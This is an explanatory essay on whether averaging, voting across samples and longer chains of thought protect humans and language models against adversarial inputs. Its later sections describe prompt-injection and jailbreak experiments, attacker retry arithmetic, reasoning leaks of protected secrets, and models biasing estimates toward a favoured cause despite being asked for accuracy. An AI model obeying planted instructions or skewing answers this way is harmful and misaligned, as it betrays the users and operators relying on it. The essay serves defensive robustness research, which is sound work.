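The two explanations differ most on pictures that fool most people at a glance. If the push is constant, people should do even worse on those pictures with more time, but if it fades, they can recover. The spider that people often took for a snake would support a fading push if most people got it wrong at first and right later. However, one picture, selected for its striking effect and with only 13 survey answers, is too little evidence to decide between the explanations. A fading push also predicts that the bias will eventually shrink when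 neither answer is right. The slowest third of answers showed no bias, and preferences under unlimited viewing were small. Both findings fit that prediction, though each has other possible causes.

Recurrent processing does not always help. In *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing*, Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied pictures whose quick and slower interpretations differ, and found that people make several inferences in rapid succession. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* describes seven experiments on how expectations from higher brain areas can hinder people trying to identify a degraded picture as it becomes clearer. An early wrong guess could thus influence how people interpret what they see next.

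A longer look also gives the viewer new evidence, which complicates both explanations. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and 63 milliseconds is too short to move it to another part of the picture. Someone with a few seconds can look directly at the ears, the paws and the background in turn. Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations for a viewer looking at the centre, so the attack might weaken as soon as the eyes move, even without averaging or recurrent processing.

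### Perturbations that survive a longer look

Some perturbations do mislead most people, and extra viewing time has so far made little difference to their effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made perturbations with "robustified" networks, whose training includes adversarial images to make them resist attacks. To fool such a network, a perturbation has to change features that also tend to matter to people.

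People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose among nine animal categories. With the strongest perturbations in the main tests, about 90 per cent of their answers differed from the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The typical change to a pixel value was about 20 steps out of 255. Random changes of the same overall size barely affect people, and perturbations made with an ordinary network also had little effect, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

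In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found the effect largely unchanged, as would be expected if the push exceeded the signal in most of these pictures. This result counts against the idea that recurrent processing reliably removes such attacks within a second, especially since the robustified networks have no feedback connections. But without a mask, the brain can keep processing a picture after it disappears, so processing time varied much less than viewing time. The standard of truth is again in question too, because the researchers counted the original photograph's category as correct, and some altered pictures may really have come to depict a different animal.

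### Wider ranges of viewing time

The range of 100 to 800 milliseconds covers only a small part of the span between a glimpse and a careful inspection. Veerabadran and colleagues used both brief and unlimited viewing, but in separate experiments and without a series of times in between. No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests the same perturbed images at viewing times from a glimpse to several seconds. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a human test that records how long people take but sets no time limit. It also offers a "Cannot tell" button alongside the ten categories, so that lucky guesses do not count as recognition when a perturbation has destroyed most of the picture.

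*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) tested a wide range of viewing times, but with pictures made entirely by AI rather than photographs altered to fool a classifier. People saw each picture for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as they wished, and judged whether it was real. At 1 second, 43 per cent of the AI-generated pictures fooled more people than chance would predict. The share fell to 30 per cent at 5 seconds, 25 per cent at 10 and 17 per cent at 20, and stayed at 17 per cent with unlimited time.

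A constant drift cannot explain that fall, because evidence that favours the wrong answer at 1 second would still favour it at 20. People may have found new evidence as they looked around, such as a malformed hand, or they may have started with a bias towards answering "real" that the evidence gradually overcame. For the remaining 17 per cent of pictures, looking for longer than 20 seconds brought no further improvement.

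## Drawing many answers from a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even with no new information, because the software adds randomness. Resampling, or running the model repeatedly and combining the answers, is therefore the closest machine counterpart to averaging away noise.

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every option that could come next, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. If one run draws "multiply" where another draws "divide", all the later probabilities change, and the two runs can end with different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable option, so repeated runs give the same answer or nearly so.

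In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method that uses this variation. The operator draws several chains of thought for one question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. This filters out mistakes when they are scattered over many wrong answers and sound reasoning keeps arriving at the right one, but it can return a wrong answer when many chains arrive at the same one.

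### Bias and variance on one question

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance by keeping each trained model fixed and asking it the same question many times. Bias here is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually measure both by training a model many times on different data.

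For example, suppose that the right answer to a question is A, and that a model picks A on 30 per cent of runs, B on 60 per cent and C on 10 per cent, but never D. The Brier score treats each answer as a list of four probabilities and adds up the squared differences from the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0). A run that picks A scores 0 and a run that picks anything else scores 2, so the average error is 0.7 × 2 = 1.40. The average answer is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0), and its own error is 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.86. That is the squared bias, and the other 0.54 is variance. Averaging E independent runs leaves

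expected error = 0.86 + 0.54/E

which has the same form as the clerk's error with a faulty scale. The averaged probabilities get closer to the truth as E grows, but B remains the favourite. An operator who returns only the most common answer would go from being right 30 per cent of the time to almost never.

An appendix by Hägele and colleagues also gives a version that counts only whether an answer is right or wrong. The bias on a question is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance raises the error rate when the most common answer is right, but it can lower the error rate when that answer is wrong, because some of the runs that give a different answer happen to be right.

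### Averaging o4-mini's answers

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models current in mid-2025, namely Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each), MMLU (a general-knowledge test) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Most estimates used 30 runs per question. On the two multiple-choice tests, those runs consisted of three draws for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance came from changes to the input.

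To test averaging, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for each of the four options. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups with no answers in common. Bias did not change, but variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged. At that rate, averaging 32 answers removes about 97 per cent of the variance.

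This result is less a discovery about o4-mini than a check on the method, since statistical theory predicts it for any independent runs of one model on one question. (On a second measure of error the bias fell slightly, because of a small adjustment that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.)

The researchers were mainly interested in variance as a share of total error, which is 39 per cent in the example above. This share was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder, and difficulty could explain the difference, as it can with people's slow errors. The researchers therefore split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of error in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same.

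But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, accuracy improved and the share of variance fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign of an unstable answer rather than its cause.

### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues called variance's share of the error "incoherence" and suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects on the forum LessWrong that this share doesn't measure the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that the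 best strategy in many games is to choose at random, which the measure would treat as noise.

Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. He accepted that parts of an accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the researchers revised the post to make the distinction clear. He said the link between longer tasks and more variable errors was extremely robust, but the relationship with model size was complex. In the Qwen3 family, for example, the share of error due to variance fell as models got larger on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

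The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short runs. On many questions, a long argument may support more of the answer options than a short one. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This objection weakens conclusions about how models reason, but it matters less for resampling, because averaging many answers reduces the variation whatever its cause.

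According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also mixes failures that need different remedies. A model may lose track of information from early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh information wrongly. The post proposes repeating failed runs with the missing information inserted just before the decision, but gives no results.

### Voting between two answers

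The arithmetic of voting is simplest when a question has two possible answers and the samples are independent. If each sample is right with probability p, the number of right answers among n samples has a binomial distribution, and the vote is right when that number exceeds n/2. For large n,

accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ((p − ½)√n / √(p(1 − p)))

The formula resembles the one for a fixed viewing time. The number of samples n replaces the time T, and the margin p − ½ replaces the net drift v − u.

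| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 11 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Suppose that p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 0.60 before an attack. An attack that lowers p to 0.55 halves its margin over 0.50, and the operator can make up for that with about four times as many samples. An attack that lowers p to 0.40 reverses the margin, and a majority vote of 101 samples is then wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples would make that vote less accurate, even though the two attacks differ by only 15 percentage points in their effect on a single sample.

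The French mathematician Condorcet published the same result for juries in 1785. His jury theorem applies to jurors who vote independently. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong.

Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so their errors are not independent. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, who revised the theorem, showed that a growing group of voters with shared evidence converges on the answer that evidence supports, even if the evidence is misleading and the answer is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that whatever the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If what they share never makes them more likely to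 be wrong than right, correlation only increases the number of voters needed to reach a given accuracy.

Samples from one language model share the question and the model's trained weights. With both fixed, the samples are independent, because the software draws new random numbers for each run. A vote over many samples therefore converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

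Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of two-option questions with p = 0.8 and the other 40 per cent with p = 0.3. Its average single-sample accuracy is 0.60, as in the first row of the table. A vote of 11 samples is right on 62 per cent of the questions, but a vote of 101 is right on only 60 per cent. The small early gain disappears because the larger vote almost always picks the wrong answer on the hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such non-monotonic accuracy in language models and also attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

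### How often one model repeats an error

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports results from two small models that each answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, 64 times. Choosing the most common answer lowered the chance of being right on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for the second, because the chance of being right rose a great deal on a few questions.

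Those counts make the harm look larger than it is, because they include every question on which voting lowered accuracy at all. A drop from 2 per cent accuracy on single runs to zero after a vote counts the same as a much larger drop. But accuracy fell severely on some questions, by as much as 47 percentage points.

Agreement among samples may give an operator only limited warning of errors. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but only weakly. GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the GPQA Diamond cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. When Ding repeated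 the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often than a smaller model's but were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a favourite wrong answer on each question is enough to explain such agreement. They estimated from one set of runs how often a model chose each wrong answer, simulated independent draws at those rates, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other runs. For five models with publicly available weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 per cent on competition mathematics. The rest may come from differences between the participants' set-ups, which would have changed the model's favourite answer from one batch of samples to another.

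These findings are consistent with the answers being independent samples around a fixed preference. They do not show where the preference comes from. It could come from a misconception in the training data or a misleading phrase in the question.

Larger models also repeat the same wrong answers, and drawing more samples cannot help in those cases. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in a run at zero temperature. Across nine models of different sizes, these repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

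On some tasks, a model's answers vary so little that there is almost nothing to average. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict individual voters' choices. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups of voters the models represented worst.

Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving the weights unchanged, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. With reasoning on, this chance was higher in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30 to 49 per cent in the larger model.

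Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding by Hägele and colleagues that longer reasoning goes with more variable errors. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning, and their measure includes the variation between right and wrong answers. Althoubi's result agrees better with their finding that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced the variable share of error in most models.

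More concentrated errors did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. On the mathematics set, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

### Asking different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often choose the same wrong answer, which limits how well they can supply the independent errors that one model lacks. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Zhang and colleagues report that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time overall. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

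*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect voting. The most common answer among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which one. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Part of the shortfall may reflect weaker models outvoting the best one.

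Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful figure. Of the questions to which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave the same wrong answer in every sample, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also gave that wrong answer in every sample for only 9.6 per cent. This test is much stricter than checking whether two models chose the same wrong option once. The Llama model was also larger and may have known more of the answers. The questions were open-ended, so the two models were less likely to give the same answer than if they had chosen from four options.

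Together, the measurements suggest that asking a second model helps more than sampling the first one again, but much less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. As with the clerk's scales, shared errors limit the gain no matter how many models are added. None of these measurements involved an attack. An attacker who optimises one text against several models at once, as researchers did with images to produce ones that fool people, would be trying to make the models' errors agree.

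### An attacker who tries again

Noise that is harmless on average can still help an attacker who may retry. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 2 per cent of runs, and that the attacker submits it again and again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.02, the attacker has a better than even chance after 35 attempts and an 87 per cent chance after 100. As the number of attempts, k, grows, the chance approaches 1 for any q above zero. The attacker needs the defender to fail only once and can throw the other results away. A test that tries each attack once would show an attack success rate of 2 per cent and miss the added risk from repeated attempts.

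The defender can respond by voting on every attempt. For each text the attacker submits, the system draws n answers and releases only the majority decision, such as whether to refuse a request. The table shows the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, for attacks with three different single-run success rates.

| Answers in each vote | 2 per cent per run | 40 per cent per run | 60 per cent per run |
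|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | above 99% | above 99% |
| 11 | below 0.001% | above 99% | above 99% |
| 101 | below 0.001% | 88% | above 99% |
| 1,001 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | above 99% |

Voting closes the gap when the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the runs and the vote is large enough for the number of attempts. A standard bound in probability theory shows how large that is. The chance that an attack wins any one vote is at most exp(−2n(½ − q)²), so to keep the total chance over k attempts below α, it is enough to use

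n = ln(k/α) / (2(½ − q)²)

If an attack succeeds on 40 per cent of runs, a majority vote over about 460 answers keeps the chance of it succeeding even once in 100 attempts below 1 per cent. A million attempts require only about twice as many answers per vote, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The gap between the attack's success rate and 50 per cent matters far more than the number of attempts. If the attack succeeds on 49 per cent of runs, 100 attempts require about 46,000 answers per vote. Above 50 per cent, voting helps the attacker, and a success rate of 60 per cent on one run becomes 75 per cent with a vote over 11 answers.

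All of this assumes that the 2 per cent success rate comes from the random draws, but it could instead come from differences between the texts. If 2 per cent of an attacker's texts work on every run and the rest never work, a single attempt with a random text still succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Repeating the same text then doesn't help the attacker, but if they try 100 different texts, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one works, and voting does not lower that figure. A tester can distinguish the two cases by running each text several times, but not from the average success rate over many texts.

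An attacker who can measure how often each text succeeds may also search for one that succeeds more than 50 per cent of the time. Voting hides some of that information if the attacker sees only the final decision, not the separate answers.

Voting is harder to apply when a model takes actions instead of answering questions. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over attempts is then impractical, because operators usually cannot reset the world between runs. If the first run deletes a file, later runs cannot restore it by voting against the deletion. Operators would have to hold the vote on each proposed action before the software carried it out.

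## Longer chains of thought under attack

A vote over many answers from one language model preserves whatever mistake the model makes most often. A longer chain of thought can change the most common answer because each step can build on the steps before it, while separate runs cannot build on one another. If a model keeps making the same mistake because it answers before doing the necessary work, extra steps can remove the mistake without any new evidence.

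### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave language models a text version of the random-dot task. The model sees one letter per conversation turn and must then name which of two target letters appeared more often. In the standard condition it sees 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The model can solve the task by keeping a running total that weights all the evidence equally, adding 1 for each occurrence of the first target and subtracting 1 for each occurrence of the second. The sign of the final total always gives the right answer.

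Seven models each read the whole sequence and then answered twice from the same conversation, once directly and once after writing up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. Any difference between the two answers therefore came from what the model did after the last letter, although for three Qwen models the random sampling settings also changed.

On a score that penalises confident mistakes, the direct answers did about as badly as guessing, and worse in all but the two conditions with the clearest majority. Xue and colleagues estimated how strongly a letter at each position influenced the answer. In direct answers, the last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and the middle ones had hardly any. A leaky accumulator similarly gives more weight to late evidence. After the models had reasoned, the weights were nearly equal across all positions,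 and the answers improved at every length and level of difficulty.

The uneven weights are a systematic bias. Suppose a sequence contains 22 As and 18 Bs, but four of its last five letters are B. A model that relies mainly on the last few letters will answer B on most runs, so a vote over its direct answers will also give B. A model that counts all 40 letters will answer A.

The reasoning seems to have worked by producing a written count. In four of the models, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. Even after reasoning, the models' attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones when they answered. But in the chains the researchers inspected, the models had gone back through the letters, written down intermediate counts, and drawn on those counts for the final answer. The researchers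 chose these chains as illustrations, and they could not rule out that the models already held a hidden count that reasoning made usable.

When the models counted in writing, the number of reasoning tokens grew markedly with the number of letters and fell only modestly when one letter had a clearer majority. The models had to count this way on every trial, because practice did not improve their direct answers. Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the direct answers became more confident and less accurate, and the last letter influenced them more.

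Longer chains also introduce random slips, but voting can reduce the resulting errors. If a model slips on 1 per cent of its counting steps, about 67 per cent of its chains will count 40 letters without a slip. Even if every slip led to a wrong answer, a vote over 11 chains would be right about 88 per cent of the time. In this example, the extra steps remove the consistent error, and voting removes most of the random errors they introduce.

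All seven models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger models may be able to count without writing anything down. The letters also arrived one per turn, and presenting them in a single block of text might produce different weights.

A second experiment, in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), separates gathering evidence from using it. Players choose which of four buttons to press, and each press lights up red or green. One button gives red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to name the biased one. Eight models played with less reasoning and with more. On average, the extra reasoning cut the loss in success rate from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points.

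The same experiment shows that evidence is of little use to a model that cannot combine it. Between the shortest and longest games, the estimated success rate rose by 40 points for models using extended reasoning and by about 3 points for models limited to a one-token answer. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

### The first large test against attacks

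In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether extra reasoning also protects against deliberate attacks. They varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks or telling them what form an attack would take.

Most of the tasks had one clearly correct answer. In the arithmetic tasks, the model was told to ignore a marked passage whose text the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

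Some attackers filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. One was a program that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. Others had access to the model's internal workings, and a separate group was made up of skilled people.

On the arithmetic tasks, for a passage of examples of any given length, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In most settings, instructions planted in web pages stopped working altogether. One published chain of thought shows how an attack can fail. The model considers answering 42, as the examples suggest, then works out that the examples are inside the passage it should ignore, and calculates 66 × 53 = 3,498.

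The attack success rate did not always fall steadily with more reasoning. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, the rate first rose and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think it rose at first because the model could not carry out the attacker's instruction with very little computation.

People found it harder to make the models break their rules at higher reasoning effort, but they still succeeded. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of effort, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

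| Level of reasoning effort | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If the attempts were independent, these averages would mean a success rate of about 9 per cent per attempt at the lowest level and 4.4 per cent at the highest. Extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts testers needed per success. At 4.4 per cent, an attacker who can make 100 attempts still has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. On the same assumption of independence, the standard error at the highest level is about five attempts, so the three middle levels cannot be told apart.

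### When the wording of the rule is the problem

Extra reasoning hardly helped against the program that could rewrite harmful requests freely. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model's rules and the software that graded its answers. Many of the requests were for information with both harmless and harmful uses. Once a rewritten request no longer showed harmful intent, the rules might allow an answer that the grading software could still count as a success for the attacker. Even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers broke the rules.

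The researchers also tested requests that were unambiguously harmful. They combined 60 prohibited requests with 35 known methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and scored the models on the worst tenth of their answers to each request. Resistance rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more. Reasoning seems to help when the rule settles what the model should do but is hard to apply.

A badly worded rule acts like a systematic bias, because every step of the reasoning uses it. Suppose a misprint on the postal clerk's notice gives the limit as 1,200 grams instead of 1,000. A parcel of 1,100 grams is over the real limit but under the printed one. If the scale has no bias but has a random error of 100 grams, the clerk accepts the parcel 84 per cent of the time after one weighing, 98 per cent after averaging four and almost always after averaging sixteen. More weighings help the clerk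 apply the printed rule accurately, which makes the wrong decision more likely.

A vague rule leaves the decision open to small influences. If a notice only forbids "heavy" parcels, the case for accepting a 1,100-gram parcel may be about as strong as the case for refusing it. The signal is then close to zero, and a slight difference in how the customer describes the parcel can decide the outcome.

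The clerk could still spot the misprint by remembering last year's notice or asking a colleague. Similarly, a model may have learned during training what a rule is for, and a longer chain of thought gives it more chance to use that knowledge. But if the model checks its reasoning only against the rule's wording, it can't tell that the wording is wrong. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rule to a law and the model to a judge. More thinking time can make the model a better judge, but someone else has to correct the rule.

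### Smaller models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, the software made it answer, and when it stopped too early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

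One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75 per cent of the instructions planted in a document when it reasoned longest, compared with about 35 per cent when it reasoned least. It protected a secret in its own instructions about 80 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. The prompts told the models to resist these attacks, and Wu and colleagues think that longer reasoning helped the models notice and follow those directions. Some of the gain may also have come because the reasoning was no longer cut off partway. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them at every length, which agrees with what Zaremba and colleagues found for ambiguous requests.

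These figures count only the final answer. Many open models also display their reasoning, and a secret that appears there has leaked. When the researchers checked the chains of thought, longer reasoning gave consistently worse results. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of chains unaffected by the planted instruction fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. In the test with secrets, the same model's resistance fell by roughly 60 per cent.

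Wu and colleagues explain this decline by saying that each extra token is another chance to reveal something, just as each retry gives an attacker another chance to succeed. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each token, it adds up to about 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000. The decline is partly a result of how the researchers measured it, because a longer version of the same chain contains everything in the shorter version and so can never score better. The harm also depends on the attacker's aim. One leaked password is enough to do damage, but a planted instruction that appears in the reasoning does nothing if the model then rejects it.

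Hiding the reasoning removes only part of this risk. Models increasingly use software tools while they reason, so a bad decision can have consequences before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100 per cent of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87 per cent with 8,000. The model did not have real tools, so the result demonstrates the danger more than it estimates its size. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

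### When the distortion comes before the reasoning

A chain of thought can only work with what the earlier parts of the model pass on to it. A model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it further. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, some attackers had full knowledge of the model, which ordinary customers do not have, and could adjust those numbers directly. When the adjustments could be any size, attackers needed only a few to succeed almost every time. When the researchers limited the size, more reasoning helped the model resist, but attackers who could make enough adjustments still often succeeded at the levels of reasoning effort tested.

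More reasoning also gives limited protection against altered photographs. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 200 images designed to fool other systems, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46 to 39 per cent for a version of o1 that accepts pictures. The paper's proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. A model that cannot make sense of an altered picture cannot apply an instruction to it, however long it reasons.

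In the vocabulary of the drift-diffusion model, training on attacked images can make the push weaker than the signal, so that more processing helps.

McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, LLaVA: one with no training on attacked images, one with light training and one with heavy training. The models classified the 200 images either immediately or after a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens. The table also includes two much larger models, which chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30.

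| Model | Normal images, direct | Normal images, with reasoning | Attacked images, direct | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no special training | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light training | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, heavy training | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

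On attacked images, reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement only in the two specially trained models. This supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to, because the difference between the trained and untrained models' gains could easily be chance. Reasoning added 6.5 points for the untrained LLaVA and 11.0 for the heavily trained one, and the reported significance levels imply that this 4.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The larger models' results do make it unlikely that size alone provides protection.

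A harder test gives clearer results. The attacker knew everything about the model and altered the picture step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers added computation by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt, and counted the steps the attacker needed. When each pixel could change by up to 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The heavily trained model gained the most, both in absolute terms and proportionally.

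The limit on the attacker also matters. With changes of at most 16 per pixel, the lightly trained model's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, though with standard errors of about 7. The heavily trained model withstood all 100 steps the researchers allowed. These results come from longer prompts, so they support the hypothesis about computation in general better than any claim specific to chains of thought.

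McDonald and colleagues also modified a reasoning model that can write thousands of tokens about a picture. Longer reasoning significantly improved its results on attacked images only after they retrained the part that processes the picture. One altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer. It was reasoning from distorted information about the picture, and writing more did not correct the distortion.

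### Unusually short and unusually long chains

Reasoning models partly decide how long to reason, which gives attackers another target. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack could make a model reason less, leaving it less protected. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators can at least watch for suspiciously short chains of thought.

Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5 per cent of runs with the most reasoning than on runs of typical length, except at the lowest effort setting. The researchers think the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that an attacker could cause this deliberately. But, as with people's slow errors, a confusing attack might cause both the long chain and the wrong answer. When the researchers raised the effort setting on the same inputs, the attacks' average success rate fell.

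The same problem can make long chains look better than they are. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models estimated obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The user asked for the most accurate estimate, so the bet should have made no difference.

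The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the note, so an unbiased model should land on the favoured side half of the time. The researchers scored bias as

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the favoured side, averaged over both versions of the bet. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that about 90 per cent of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 per cent.

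When Betley and colleagues divided each model's runs into five groups by reasoning length, longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models, except the Qwen models and Gemini 2.5. The researchers warn against concluding that reasoning removed the bias, because a model may stop as soon as its estimate falls on the favoured side and continue revising when it does not. Long chains would then contain a large share of the runs that started on the other side.

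A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model makes up to three unbiased estimates and stops at the first one on the favoured side. Half of its chains end after one estimate and a quarter after two, all on the favoured side. The remaining quarter reach a third estimate, which falls on either side equally often. The longest chains therefore show no bias, but the bias over all runs is 0.75. The freedom to continue reasoning creates this bias, since a model limited to one estimate would have none.
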